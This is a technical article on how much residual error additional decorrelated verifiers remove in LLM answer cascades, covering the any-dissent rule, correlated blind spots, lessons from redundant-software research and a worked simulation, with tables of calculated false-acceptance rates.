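# Decorrelated verifier ensembles: how much residual error each extra check removes, and at what cost

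## Verifiers, blind spots and the any-dissent rule

A decorrelated verifier ensemble is a group of automatic checkers, chosen because they make different mistakes, that all examine the same answer before a user receives it. Operators of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often have a cheap model write the answer and a second model or program decide whether it is fit to send. One checker will let some wrong answers through. Several checkers with different weaknesses ought to let through fewer, but each costs money on every query, so the useful measure is how much error one more check removes for its price.

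Such checks are usually used in cascades. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) describes a cascade as a cheap model that defers to an expensive one on queries where confidence is low. Cascades are attractive because of the price gap between the models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses a hypothetical price list, set within the range of commercial rates in September 2026, on which the top model costs 25 times as much per token (the word fragment by which providers bill) as the smallest. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) reports that the pioneering cascade FrugalGPT cut costs by up to 98%, and that AutoMix, which has the cheap model check its own answer first, cut them by more than 50%.

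In the cascades relevant here, a generator answers the question. A separate verifier, which may be another model or an ordinary program, receives the question and the answer and returns accept or reject. If the verifier accepts, the system delivers the answer. If it rejects, the system sends the question to a more expensive model or a person, which is called escalation.

### One verifier and 1,000 queries

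Take 1,000 queries and a generator that gets 100 of them wrong. The base error rate, q, is 0.10. Nobody running the system knows which 100 these are; finding out takes an oracle, meaning some source of ground truth such as an answer key. Now add a verifier, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy:

| Generator's answer | Accepted and delivered | Rejected and escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
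| Correct | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The verifier accepts 40 of the 100 wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate, β, is 0.40. Those 40 answers are its blind spot, and some papers call β the blind-spot rate. It also rejects 18 of the 900 correct answers, so its false rejection rate, f, is 0.02. The residual error is the share of all queries on which a wrong answer passes verification and reaches the user. Here it is 40 in 1,000, or q × β = 0.04. This excludes any mistakes the expensive model makes on the 78 escalated questions.

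This verifier gets 942 of 1,000 verdicts right, an accuracy of 94.2%, but a verifier that accepted everything would score 90%, because 90% of the answers are correct. In general, accuracy is 1 − qβ − (1 − q)f, so β has little effect on it when q is small. A different verifier with a β of 0.10 and 48 false rejections would also score 94.2%, but it would let through 10 wrong answers instead of 40.

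Real judges show the same gap. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 LLMs judge LLM-written feedback on 366 buggy Python programs from high-school students. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so missing most of it barely lowered overall accuracy. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be about 91% accurate, slightly worse than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything.

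In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study of 37 models, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) likewise say that accuracy alone gives an incomplete picture. They report the two error rates separately and add "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. In the running example, the gain is 95.7% minus 90%, or 5.7 percentage points.

Some verifiers lean towards rejecting answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on noisy verifiers, cites an LLM verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems, but also a specialised scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of LLM agents, and every model's programs were worse at accepting valid solutions (21.1% to 70.2%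 accepted) than at rejecting invalid ones (79.2% to 96.3% rejected). The case for an ensemble applies to verifiers that accept too much, not to those that lean towards rejecting, where β is already low and a second verifier that can reject answers would be the wrong addition.

### False acceptance rises with the strength of the generator

β is a property of a pair. The same verifier can have a small blind spot on one generator's mistakes and a large one on another's. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how much it moves.

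β is hard to observe where it matters, because an operator with an oracle would not need a verifier. Rajput and his co-authors therefore measured it on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems with an answer key, which they hid from the verifier. The generators were Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (0.5B to 32B). Each wrote out a solution and a final answer to 300 problems. The verifier, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, received the problem and the solution and judged whether the solution was correct. The oracle checked whether each final answer exactly matched the key, and β was the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

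With the verifier fixed, β was 0.12 for the 0.5B generator (95% interval 0.08 to 0.17) and 0.55 for the 14B generator (0.44 to 0.66). The values from 7B to 32B are indistinguishable within the noise, with intervals running from roughly 0.35 to 0.65, so the sweep supports a rise that levels off but does not resolve any finer pattern among the larger generators. The intervals are wide because only wrong answers count towards β, and a generator that is usually right produces few. The verifier and generators date from 2024, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to current models than the values are.

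Residual error is q × β, and β grew by a factor of about 4.6 between those two generators, so the base error rate q would have to fall by the same factor just to keep the number of delivered errors constant. With invented error rates, for example, a weak generator that is wrong on 300 of 1,000 queries delivers 36 wrong answers at a β of 0.12, while a much better one that is wrong on 100 delivers 55 at a β of 0.55.

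Rajput and colleagues argue that the rise occurs because a stronger generator makes subtler errors, which are harder for any fixed verifier to catch. Their sweep does not test this directly, and two other explanations would fit the results. A strong generator fails mostly on hard problems, so its errors may be harder to catch because the questions are harder. The oracle may also have marked some correct answers wrong. The smallest subset of wrong answers behind the intervals held about 70, which is 23% of 300 problems and a lot for a large model on grade-school arithmetic. If exact matching rejected some good solutions because of how the final answer was written, the verifier was right to accept them, and β at the top of the range is overstated.

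*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, makes both explanations less likely to be the whole story. It crossed 15 generators with 15 verifiers, added an LLM grader to the automatic matching to miss fewer correct answers, and compared generators only on problems that all of them had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, a Qwen2.5-72B verifier rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, giving β values of 0.32 and 0.83. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how many errors the verifiers caught. Zhou and colleagues also had an LLM look for surface-level flaws such as self-contradictions, which became rarer as generators got stronger. The strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently. This is decent support for the explanation that stronger models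 make subtler errors, though it too relies on a model's judgement of what counts as a surface flaw.

### The any-dissent rule

One way to lower β is to use a stronger verifier, which costs more. Another is to use an ensemble of m verifiers and accept an answer only if all m accept it. This is the any-dissent rule, since a single objection is enough to reject the answer. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call it pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) calls it "pessimistic voting", and Han (2026) calls it all-accept gating in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*.

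Let J, the joint false acceptance rate, be the share of wrong answers that all m verifiers accept. For two verifiers, J is the chance that one accepts a wrong answer, multiplied by the chance that the other accepts it given that the first one did. If their misses are independent, the condition makes no difference and the second factor is just the second verifier's own false acceptance rate. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the general result for any number of verifiers: the joint rate is the product of the individual rates. With m verifiers of equal β,

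J = βᵐ

and the residual error is q × βᵐ. The independence has to hold among wrong answers. Two decent verifiers will agree on most traffic anyway, since both accept most of the correct answers, and that agreement is harmless.

In the running example β is 0.40, so on average two independent verifiers accept 16 of the 100 wrong answers, three accept 6.4 and four accept 2.6. Each added verifier removes 60% of the remaining errors. The second therefore prevents 24 errors per 1,000 queries and the fourth only about 4, although both use the same number of calls.

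Under majority voting, three independent verifiers with a β of 0.40 accept a wrong answer 35% of the time, against 6.4% under the any-dissent rule. At a β of 0.55, the value measured for the 14B generator, the majority accepts 57% of wrong answers, more than the 55% that one verifier would accept alone. Aksu gives the general result that when each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters drives the majority towards certain error. Under the any-dissent rule, each added independent verifier reduces the share of wrong answers accepted as long as β is below 1, because the verifiers' β values are multiplied together.

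Experiments match the arithmetic at least in direction. On 300 graded solutions to Olympiad-level proof problems, Huang and colleagues found that adding verifier calls barely changed performance under majority voting but steadily improved it when a single objection was enough to reject a solution. Jain and colleagues tried a milder veto, rejecting an output if at least 4 of 14 judges objected, and caught 30.9% of invalid outputs, compared with 19.2% for a simple majority.

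The verifiers in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, however, were repeated calls to one model. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same scheme, accepting a proof only if all k runs accept it, and notes that more runs catch more errors but also reject more correct proofs. Repetition helps when a model's verdict varies from run to run. If a model accepts a certain wrong proof half the time, four runs will all accept it about 6% of the time. If it accepts the proof every time, sixty-four runs are no better than one. An ensemble of different verifiers is meant to catch these consistent misses, which it can do only if the verifiers don't all miss the same answers.

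Suppose every verifier of the kind in use accepts the same 10 of the 100 wrong answers, and each also accepts 30 of the other 90, independently of the other verifiers. Each verifier still accepts 40 wrong answers in total, so its β is still 0.40 and testing it alone gives the same result as before.

| Verifiers (m) | Wrong answers delivered per 1,000, independent misses | Wrong answers delivered per 1,000, 10 shared misses |
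|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 11.1 |

The right-hand column can never fall below 10. This minimum, as a share of wrong answers, is the residual agreement, a, which is 0.10 here. The correlation between two verifiers' accept-or-reject verdicts on the same wrong answer (the verdict correlation) is only 0.17 in this example, yet four verifiers let through more than four times as many errors as the independence formula predicts.

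Rajput and colleagues tested an ensemble of different verifiers in a simulation, where they could set the blind spots by hand. Each simulated verifier has a blind region, a set of inputs on which it accepts every answer. This region covers a share ρ of all inputs. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the inputs, β is close to ρ, and slightly higher when the verifier also accepts an occasional wrong answer outside the region.

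### Four premises

The case for buying a second, third or fourth verifier stands or falls with four premises.

1. Each verifier misses only some of the errors. This is the easiest to grant, but the degree matters. At a β of 0.40, four independent verifiers leave 2.6% of wrong answers standing. At the 0.83 that Zhou and colleagues' figures imply for a strong generator, four leave 47%.

2. The verifiers' misses are independent. The formula J = βᵐ needs this in full, and the remedy needs at least a good part of it. Han argues that it usually fails in practice, because verifiers built from the same model family, prompt style or training data as the generator share blind spots with it.

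3. Something better replaces a rejected answer. In the example, one verifier catches 60 wrong answers, but if the expensive model also fails on 20 of those questions, only 40 users are better off. Rejected questions are likely to be harder than average. In a preliminary test on GSM8K, Elbakoury and colleagues found that the strong model did worse on them than its overall accuracy predicted. The 18 correct answers that the verifier rejected go to the expensive model too, and some may come back wrong.

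4. The errors prevented are worth more than the calls. Even with full independence, the second verifier in the example costs 1,000 calls to stop 24 errors, about 42 calls for each, and the fourth costs about 260 calls for each. Whether that is cheap depends on what a wrong answer costs whoever relies on it, and on the added expense of escalating correct answers that one more verifier happened to reject.

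## The simulation that measured the trade: one verifier against four

Rajput and colleagues built the verifiers in their simulation from scratch, so they could largely control how many misses two verifiers shared, which isn't possible with real models. The simulation measures what four verifiers achieve that one does not.

Rajput and his co-authors tested the ensemble as a side experiment. They mainly studied a cascade that retrains its own generator. A stronger model (the teacher) answers the escalated questions, and its answers become training examples, so the generator should make fewer mistakes and need less help each round. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the question is not escalated, so the generator gets no corrected example to train on. They therefore expected delivered error to level off above zero. They call this level the floor, and they wanted to know how far an ensemble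 would lower it.

The researchers could not test this on real models, because retraining made the models worse. With a Qwen2.5-7B generator on GSM8K, the true share of wrong answers reaching the user ranged from 14% to 32% across the retraining rounds, while it stayed near 13% for a copy they did not retrain. Changing the teacher did not help. In the worst cases the generator got every answer wrong, because training on hard and unfamiliar examples had broken its output format. The floor has a clear meaning only if retraining improves the generator, so the researchers built a small artificial task on which it does.

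### The task, the generator and the verifiers

Each input is a list of 20 numbers that belongs to one of ten classes. A small neural network with random, fixed weights defines the correct class, so the researchers know the right answer for every input. The generator is a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on 300 random features of the input. It starts with 140 labelled examples and gets 43.8% of inputs wrong.

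A verifier has two parts. The first is a stronger classifier of the same type, with 450 features and 5,000 labelled training examples. It classifies the input itself, and the verifier accepts the generator's answer only if the two classes match. The second part is the blind region. The researchers made each one by splitting the input space with a flat boundary at a random angle, placed so that a share ρ of inputs (0.7 in the main runs) falls on the blind side.

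Outside the blind region, a verifier still accepts a wrong answer when the strong classifier makes the same mistake as the generator. These false accepts raise the measured β to 0.764, above the 0.55 that Rajput and colleagues found for the 14B generator.

In each of eight rounds, the generator answers 600 new inputs, and the teacher supplies the true class for every answer the verifier rejects. The researchers then retrain the generator from scratch on the original examples plus all the corrections so far. They test it on 3,000 separate inputs and repeat the procedure with 20 random seeds. The floor is the average delivered error over the last three rounds.

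In the ensemble, each of the m verifiers has its own blind region, cut at its own random angle and again covering 70% of inputs. The ensemble uses the any-dissent rule.

| | One verifier | Four verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint false acceptance rate before retraining | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Error floor after retraining | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Verifier calls per query | 1 | 4 |

Using four verifiers instead of one adds three calls per query and keeps about 11 more wrong answers per 100 queries from reaching users, or roughly 27 extra calls for each error prevented. The same experiment tested random audits against the true labels, which used fewer resources and prevented fewer errors.

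Adding verifiers also adds calls to the teacher, which in a real cascade is the expensive model. Before any retraining, one verifier catches about 10 wrong answers per 100 queries and four catch about 26, and each caught answer goes to the teacher. The paper's figure of m calls per query leaves out these teacher calls.

### Why four verifiers accept 40% of wrong answers and not 24%

If the blind regions were the only source of misses, a wrong answer would get past four verifiers only when its input lay in all four regions. That happens with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24, but the measured figure is 0.40. Rajput and colleagues attribute the gap to the strong classifier, which sometimes agrees with a wrong answer outside the blind region.

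The paper does not give a formula for the gap, but one can be reconstructed from its published numbers if we assume that all the verifiers in the ensemble share a single strong classifier and differ only in their blind regions. The paper specifies that the blind regions are independent, but not whether the classifier is shared.

Take a wrong answer, and let a be the probability that the strong classifier picks the same wrong class as the generator. If it does, every verifier accepts. Those that are blind to the input accept anything, and the others find a match. If it does not, which has probability 1 − a, a verifier accepts only when the input lies in its blind region, and all m are blind to it with probability ρᵐ. Adding the two cases gives

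J(m) = a + (1 − a)ρᵐ

Setting the one-verifier result, 0.764, equal to a + (1 − a) × 0.7 gives a ≈ 0.213. At m = 4, the formula then gives 0.402, which agrees with the measured 0.40. Four fully independent verifiers, each with its own classifier making unrelated mistakes, would together accept only 0.764⁴ of wrong answers, or about 0.34.

| Verifiers (m) | Blind regions alone (0.7ᵐ) | Reconstructed J | J if fully independent (0.764ᵐ) | Reconstructed residual error, no retraining |
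|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.446 | 0.212 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.402 | 0.341 | 0.176 |
| 8 | 0.058 | 0.259 | 0.116 | 0.113 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.213 | 0 | 0.093 |

All the values in the table are calculated. For the J column, the simulation provides measurements only at one verifier and at four, and the formula uses only the one-verifier measurement.

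With two verifiers, the shared classifier raises J only from 0.58 to 0.60. With eight, J is more than twice what it would be if the verifiers were independent, and no number of verifiers brings it below 0.213. The correlation between any two verifiers' verdicts is only about 0.08 in this reconstruction, so an operator who tested a pair could easily conclude that they were independent.

The residual agreement is less surprising because the "strong" classifier is probably weak. In one control run, the generator trained on true labels for every input it saw, several thousand in all, and still got 24.8% of inputs wrong. The verifiers' classifier has a similar design and trained on 5,000 labels, so it is probably wrong on roughly a quarter of inputs too, and some of its mistakes will coincide with the generator's.

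Han derives the general version of this formula. Each wrong answer has its own acceptance rate, which is the chance that a verifier from the family accepts it. J is the average, over all wrong answers, of that rate raised to the power m. The reconstruction has two kinds of wrong answer. A share a of them has an acceptance rate of 1 and the rest have a rate of 0.7, so J is a × 1ᵐ + (1 − a) × 0.7ᵐ. As m grows, the m-th power of every rate below 1 shrinks towards zero, so J approaches the share of wrong answers with a rate of exactly 1.

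The same limit applies to the odds that an accepted answer is correct. Aksu proves that each independent check multiplies those odds by a fixed factor, so adding checks can keep raising them indefinitely. Here, ignoring false rejections, that factor would be 1/0.764, or about 1.3 per verifier. But with a residual agreement of 0.213, all the verifiers together can multiply the odds by at most 1/0.213, or about 4.7.

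The evidence for the reconstruction is modest, because it derives one constant from one number and matches only one other. A slightly different design could match that number too. For example, if each verifier had its own classifier but all of them were trained on the same 5,000 examples, they would often make the same mistakes, and J could still be close to 0.40.

There is also a small discrepancy with a separate set of single-verifier runs, in which the researchers varied the size of the blind region. The lowest β they report is 0.19. Under the formula, β cannot be below a, because even a verifier with no blind region accepts the wrong answers on which the classifier agrees. So a should be 0.19 or less in those runs, and a value of 0.19 would put J at 0.38 for four verifiers. The difference could arise if wrong answers fall slightly more often inside the blind regions than outside. It is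 safer to read a as "about 0.2" than to rely on the third decimal.

### Residual error and the retrained floor

The fall in J from 0.76 to 0.40 and the fall in the floor from 0.25 to 0.14 apply to different situations. If an operator adds verifiers without changing the generator, the residual error is q × J. With q at 0.438, that is 0.335 for one verifier and about 0.176 for four. Rajput and colleagues measured an error of 0.334 for one verifier in a control without retraining, but the figure for four is only calculated.

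The measured floors are lower because retraining also corrects some errors that the verifiers missed. The one-verifier runs show the size of this effect. The last two rows below use a perfect verifier, so no wrong answer passes.

| What the generator learns from | Generator's own error after eight rounds | Delivered error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no retraining) | 0.438 | 0.334 |
| Corrections of rejected answers | 0.304 | 0.249 |
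| The same, plus accepted answers treated as correct | 0.356 | 0.296 |
| Corrections of all wrong answers | 0.283 | 0 |
| True labels for all inputs | 0.248 | 0 |

In the second row, no accepted error entered the training data, yet delivered error fell by a quarter, from 0.334 to 0.249. The generator learned from inputs outside the blind region and improved inside it as well. Retraining did more for the errors that the verifier could catch, which fell by nearly half, from 0.103 to about 0.055. The remaining errors were therefore harder to catch, and the verifier accepted about 82% of them, up from 76% at the start. The ensemble's J of 0.40 is also a starting value, and it probably rose during retraining for the same reason.

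Treating accepted answers as correct, as in the third row, undoes part of the gain because it trains the generator to repeat the errors the verifier missed.

Retraining lowers delivered error by about 0.085 with one verifier but only about 0.036 with four, so the three extra verifiers prevent about 11 wrong answers per 100 queries with retraining, compared with about 16 without it. They reduce error by a similar proportion in both cases (44% with retraining, 47% without), so the proportion is the better figure to take from this experiment, at least for a generator and verifiers built like these.

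Rajput and colleagues also offer a simple model of the carry-over. Each round, retraining removes some of the errors the verifier can catch, and a fixed fraction of that reduction, γ, also comes off the errors it cannot catch. If the catchable errors eventually go to zero, the floor is

q × β − γ × q × (1 − β)

where q and β are the values before retraining. They fit γ to the one-verifier result and get about 0.83. The ensemble offers a test of that number, though the paper does not report one. Four verifiers catch about 0.262 at the start, so the same γ would give a floor of 0.176 − 0.83 × 0.262, which is below zero. An error rate cannot be negative, and the measured floor of 0.14 implies a γ of only about 0.14. The fitted constant describes the one-verifier runs and cannot be used to forecast what retraining will add to a larger ensemble.

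One likely reason is that the generator has little room left to improve. Even with true labels for everything, it is wrong on 24.8% of inputs. If four verifiers accepted 40% of those errors, users would still receive about 10 wrong answers per 100 queries, which is close to the measured 14.

### What does not carry over to real systems

Rajput and colleagues call the exchange rates "properties of the synthetic geometry, not portable constants". In the reconstructed formula, they depend entirely on ρ and a. If a stays at 0.213 but each blind region shrinks from 70% of inputs to 30%, one verifier accepts 45% of wrong answers, two accept 28% and four accept 22%. The second verifier then accounts for most of the reduction, and the third and fourth together remove only another 6 percentage points, compared with nearly 20 at the original ρ of 0.7. Anyone who took "four verifiers roughly halve the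 error" as a rule would use too many verifiers in one case and might use too few in another.

The blind regions are also fixed by design and depend only on the input. A real verifier's mistakes depend on the answer as well. It may reject a clumsy wrong solution and accept a polished wrong one to the same problem. Its blind spot can therefore move when the generator changes, as happened in the researchers' tests on GSM8K. They list the fixed region first among the study's limitations and note that a moving one could weaken their result about the floor.

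The simulation also assumes that the blind regions are independent. Two random directions in a 20-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, so the regions overlap about as much as chance would suggest. The blind spots of language models trained on much the same text may overlap more. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a study of how to divide a fixed budget between generating answers and checking them, reports that a third of wrong answers on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. That figure alone does not prove that the judges share blind spots, because eight independent judges would produce it if each accepted about 61% of wrong answers. But Iyengar treats it as a sign of correlated mistakes, and if that is right, a real ensemble would have a higher residual agreement relative to its β than the simulated one.

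The simulation's ten-way task also matters, because a is the chance that two classifiers pick the same wrong class out of nine. A written proof or a block of code can go wrong in many ways, so "the same wrong answer" has no clear meaning there. J still has a clear meaning, because an operator with an answer key can count the wrong answers that all the verifiers accept, but the simulated value of a doesn't help predict that count.

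Finally, the simulated teacher is never wrong, so every rejection ends with the user getting a correct answer, even when the verifier rejected a correct one. An extra verifier can therefore add cost in this experiment but not errors. In a real cascade, the expensive model fails on some of the questions it receives, so four verifiers would achieve less than the simulation shows, even if their blind spots were just as independent.

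## Why different verifiers accept the same wrong answers

Two verifiers can miss the same errors even if their training and design differ, because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. An answer that has already fooled one verifier is probably one of the convincing ones. This alone makes the formula J = βᵐ inaccurate.

Suppose again that there are 100 wrong answers, of which 50 contain an obvious error that any verifier accepts with probability 0.1, and 50 contain a subtle error that any verifier accepts with probability 0.7. Suppose also that the verifiers' verdicts on any given answer are independent. The first verifier accepts 5 of the obvious errors and 35 of the subtle ones, which gives a β of 0.40, as in the running example. The second verifier accepts 10% of those 5 and 70% of those 35, so 25 wrong answers get past both, compared with the 16 predicted by the independence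 formula.

To put this in general terms, let p be the probability that a verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. Then β is the mean of p over all wrong answers, and J for two verifiers is the mean of p². The mean of a squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so

J(2) = β² + Var(p)

In the example, J(2) = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. A variance is never negative, so J(2) is at least β², and it equals β² only if a verifier is equally likely to accept each wrong answer. The verdict correlation is the variance divided by β(1 − β), or about 0.38 here.

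### The same problem in redundant software

The argument is four decades old and comes from work on critical software such as flight control. Engineers hoped to make this software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and running all the versions together. They often estimated the reliability of the combined system as they would for hardware, by assuming that the versions failed independently.

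Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, worked out what that assumption requires. They modeled a project as drawing its versions at random from a large population of programs written to one specification. Their counterpart of p is the share of this population that fails on a given input. They proved that randomly drawn versions fail independently if and only if this share is the same for practically every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications. The condition fails, for example, if most inputs cause no failures but a few cause some programs to fail.

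The teams in this model never communicate, so their work is independent, but their programs still fail together. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, illustrates this with two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely than usual to fail too. He credits Hughes (1987) with a similar model for hardware.

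Even when programs rarely fail, the independence formula can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. In one of the hypothetical populations that Eckhardt and Lee examined, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If a system built from two of these programs fails only when both do, as under the any-dissent rule, their figures give about 6 joint failures per million runs, roughly 145 times what independence predicts. The second program still prevents 97% of the first one's failures.

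*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with only five possible inputs. Most of the failures come from two of them, on which 60% and 70% of programs fail. One program fails with probability 0.0058, and two fail together with probability 0.0037. That is about 110 times what the independence formula predicts, a factor similar to the previous case, but here the second program prevents only 36% of failures. The factor is therefore a poor guide to the value of a second check, which depends on how often the second check misses what the first one missed. This rate is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p, and it is 0.03 in the NASA example and 0.64 in this one.

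Littlewood and colleagues recount an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. As the theory describes, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three that decided by majority were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions, but some groups did worse than some individual programs. People wrote these programs in the 1980s, so the experiment supports the general mechanism but not any specific figure for language models.

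### Verifiers that find different errors hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over versions drawn at random from one population. As they point out, it doesn't rule out a pair of versions that never fail on the same input. An operator who chooses verifiers deliberately may be able to find such a pair, or at least one with fewer shared failures than a random pair would have.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop with deliberately different methods. An input may then be hard for one method and easy for another. They showed that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure, and that in theory the versions could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

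Each wrong answer has two probabilities of being accepted, one for each kind of verifier. For a mixed pair, J is the mean of the product of these probabilities, which equals the product of the two β values plus the covariance of the probabilities. The covariance is positive when both kinds tend to accept the same wrong answers, which raises J above its value under independence, and negative when one kind tends to reject the wrong answers that the other accepts, which lowers J below that value.

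A second kind of verifier might have the opposite weakness on the same 100 wrong answers, accepting the obvious slips with probability 0.7 and the subtle ones with probability 0.1. Each kind would still have a β of 0.40, so testing them one at a time would show no difference in their error rates. The four-verifier mix in the table has two of each kind.

| Verifiers (m) | Wrong answers accepted, all of one kind | If independent | Mix of two opposite kinds |
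|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The last column is a hypothetical best case. A verifier that misses errors others catch easily and catches errors they tend to miss would be unusual, though a program that checks arithmetic and a model that checks reasoning might partly complement each other in this way. If some errors are hard for every verifier, the covariance will be positive.

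A mixed pair always accepts no more wrong answers than the average of the two unmixed pairs. This is because the square of the difference between two numbers is never negative, so their product can't exceed the average of their squares. If the two kinds of verifier are about equally good, mixing them is at worst harmless. If one kind is much better, two verifiers of that kind may still beat the mix, because the average includes the poor pair.

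Littlewood and Miller also found an optimal way to allocate different methods among versions for certain systems that work as long as one version works. The any-dissent rule resembles this arrangement. For systems that need two out of three versions to work, they found no simple optimum without assuming conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

### The independent baseline

Aksu's odds result for independent verifiers is the baseline for measuring how much damage uneven difficulty does as an ensemble grows. With false rejections included, each verifier multiplies the odds of correctness by (1 − f)/β, so the log-odds rise linearly with the number of verifiers.

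In Aksu's example, a generator is right 55% of the time, and each verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4, and 99.9% of the answers that five verifiers all accept are correct. *Maestro Order* (2026), a companion report by the same author, checked the law in simulation. Three verifiers that each multiplied the odds by 8 raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 99.8%, as predicted. This confirms the algebra, but it can't show that real verifiers are independent.

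Aksu sets two limits on this growth, one of which is the available evidence. Verifiers that all work from the same material can't together make a better decision than the best possible judge of that material. This hardly matters for a complete mathematical proof, since the text contains everything needed to decide whether the proof is valid. But if an answer quotes today's exchange rate, a hundred verifiers without a current source can't check it any better than one could.

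The other limit is that majority voting can do worse than a single verifier even when β is below one half. In the example of obvious and subtle slips, a verifier accepts each subtle slip with probability 0.7, so a majority vote among many verifiers would accept all 50 subtle slips, while a single verifier would accept 40 slips in total.

Aksu left the theory of partially correlated verifiers under the any-dissent rule as an open problem. Han wrote a paper in July 2026 to address it.

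### Later verifiers face the errors that fooled the earlier ones

Like Eckhardt and Lee, Han assumes that each wrong answer has its own probability p of being accepted and that the verdicts are independent once p is fixed. Because β depends on the generator, the distribution of p has to cover the errors that the generator in use makes.

The paper's notation is easy to misread, because some of its letters have other meanings in related work.

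| Quantity | Symbol | Han's symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Number of verifiers | m | k |
| Probability that a verifier accepts a given wrong answer | p | α |
| False acceptance rate (the mean of p) | β | ᾱ |
| Share of correct answers that a verifier accepts | 1 − f | β |
| Joint false acceptance rate | J | m_k |
| Verdict correlation | none | ρ_v (unrelated to the blind region ρ) |
| Residual agreement | a | 1 − π |
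| Share of the generator's answers that are correct | 1 − q | p₀ |

J for m verifiers is the mean of pᵐ, the formula that also fitted the simulation by Rajput and colleagues. If verifiers never reject correct answers, which Han assumes at first and later drops, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

(1 − q) / (1 − q + qJ)

The odds of correctness are therefore the generator's original odds divided by J. Each new verifier divides those odds by the share of surviving errors it accepts. If the verifiers are independent, that share is always β. In Han's model it rises with every verifier, because the errors that survive are the ones the next verifier is most likely to accept.

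In the example with obvious and subtle errors, the first verifier accepts 40% of the wrong answers. The second accepts 62.5% of the errors that got past the first, the third 68.8% of those that remain, and the fourth 69.8%. The verifiers are identical, but the acceptance rate rises because the mix of errors changes. By the fourth check, nearly all the remaining errors are subtle, and the rate can't rise above 70%. Running all four verifiers at once would leave the same number of errors.

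The log-odds therefore follow a curve that flattens instead of a straight line. The two agree for the first verifier and diverge from the second onwards. Han concludes that correlation leaves the first verifier's effect unchanged but makes extrapolating from it unreliable. An operator who measures β correctly on a single verifier can still badly overestimate the effect of five verifiers.

### From exponential to power-law decay

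To get numbers, Han needs a shape for the distribution of p and uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters. Call them u and w. The mean, β, is u/(u + w), and the verdict correlation is 1/(u + w + 1). J then has an exact formula:

J(m) = u/(u + w) × (u + 1)/(u + w + 1) × … × (u + m − 1)/(u + w + m − 1)

Each factor is the share of surviving errors that the next verifier accepts. In Han's worked case, β and the verdict correlation are both 0.3, so u is 0.7 and w is about 1.63. The first five factors are 0.30, 0.51, 0.62, 0.69 and 0.74. The tenth is 0.86, so the tenth verifier accepts 86% of the wrong answers that the first nine all accepted, though on its own it would accept only 30% of wrong answers.

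Half of the generator's answers are correct in this case. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong, with J calculated from the formulas.

| Verifiers (m) | J if independent | J with correlation 0.3 | Accepted answers that are wrong, if independent | Accepted answers that are wrong, with correlation 0.3 | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 1 |
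| 2 | 0.09 | 0.153 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.095 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.049 | 0.24% | 4.7% | about 20 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.018 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | about 3,000 |

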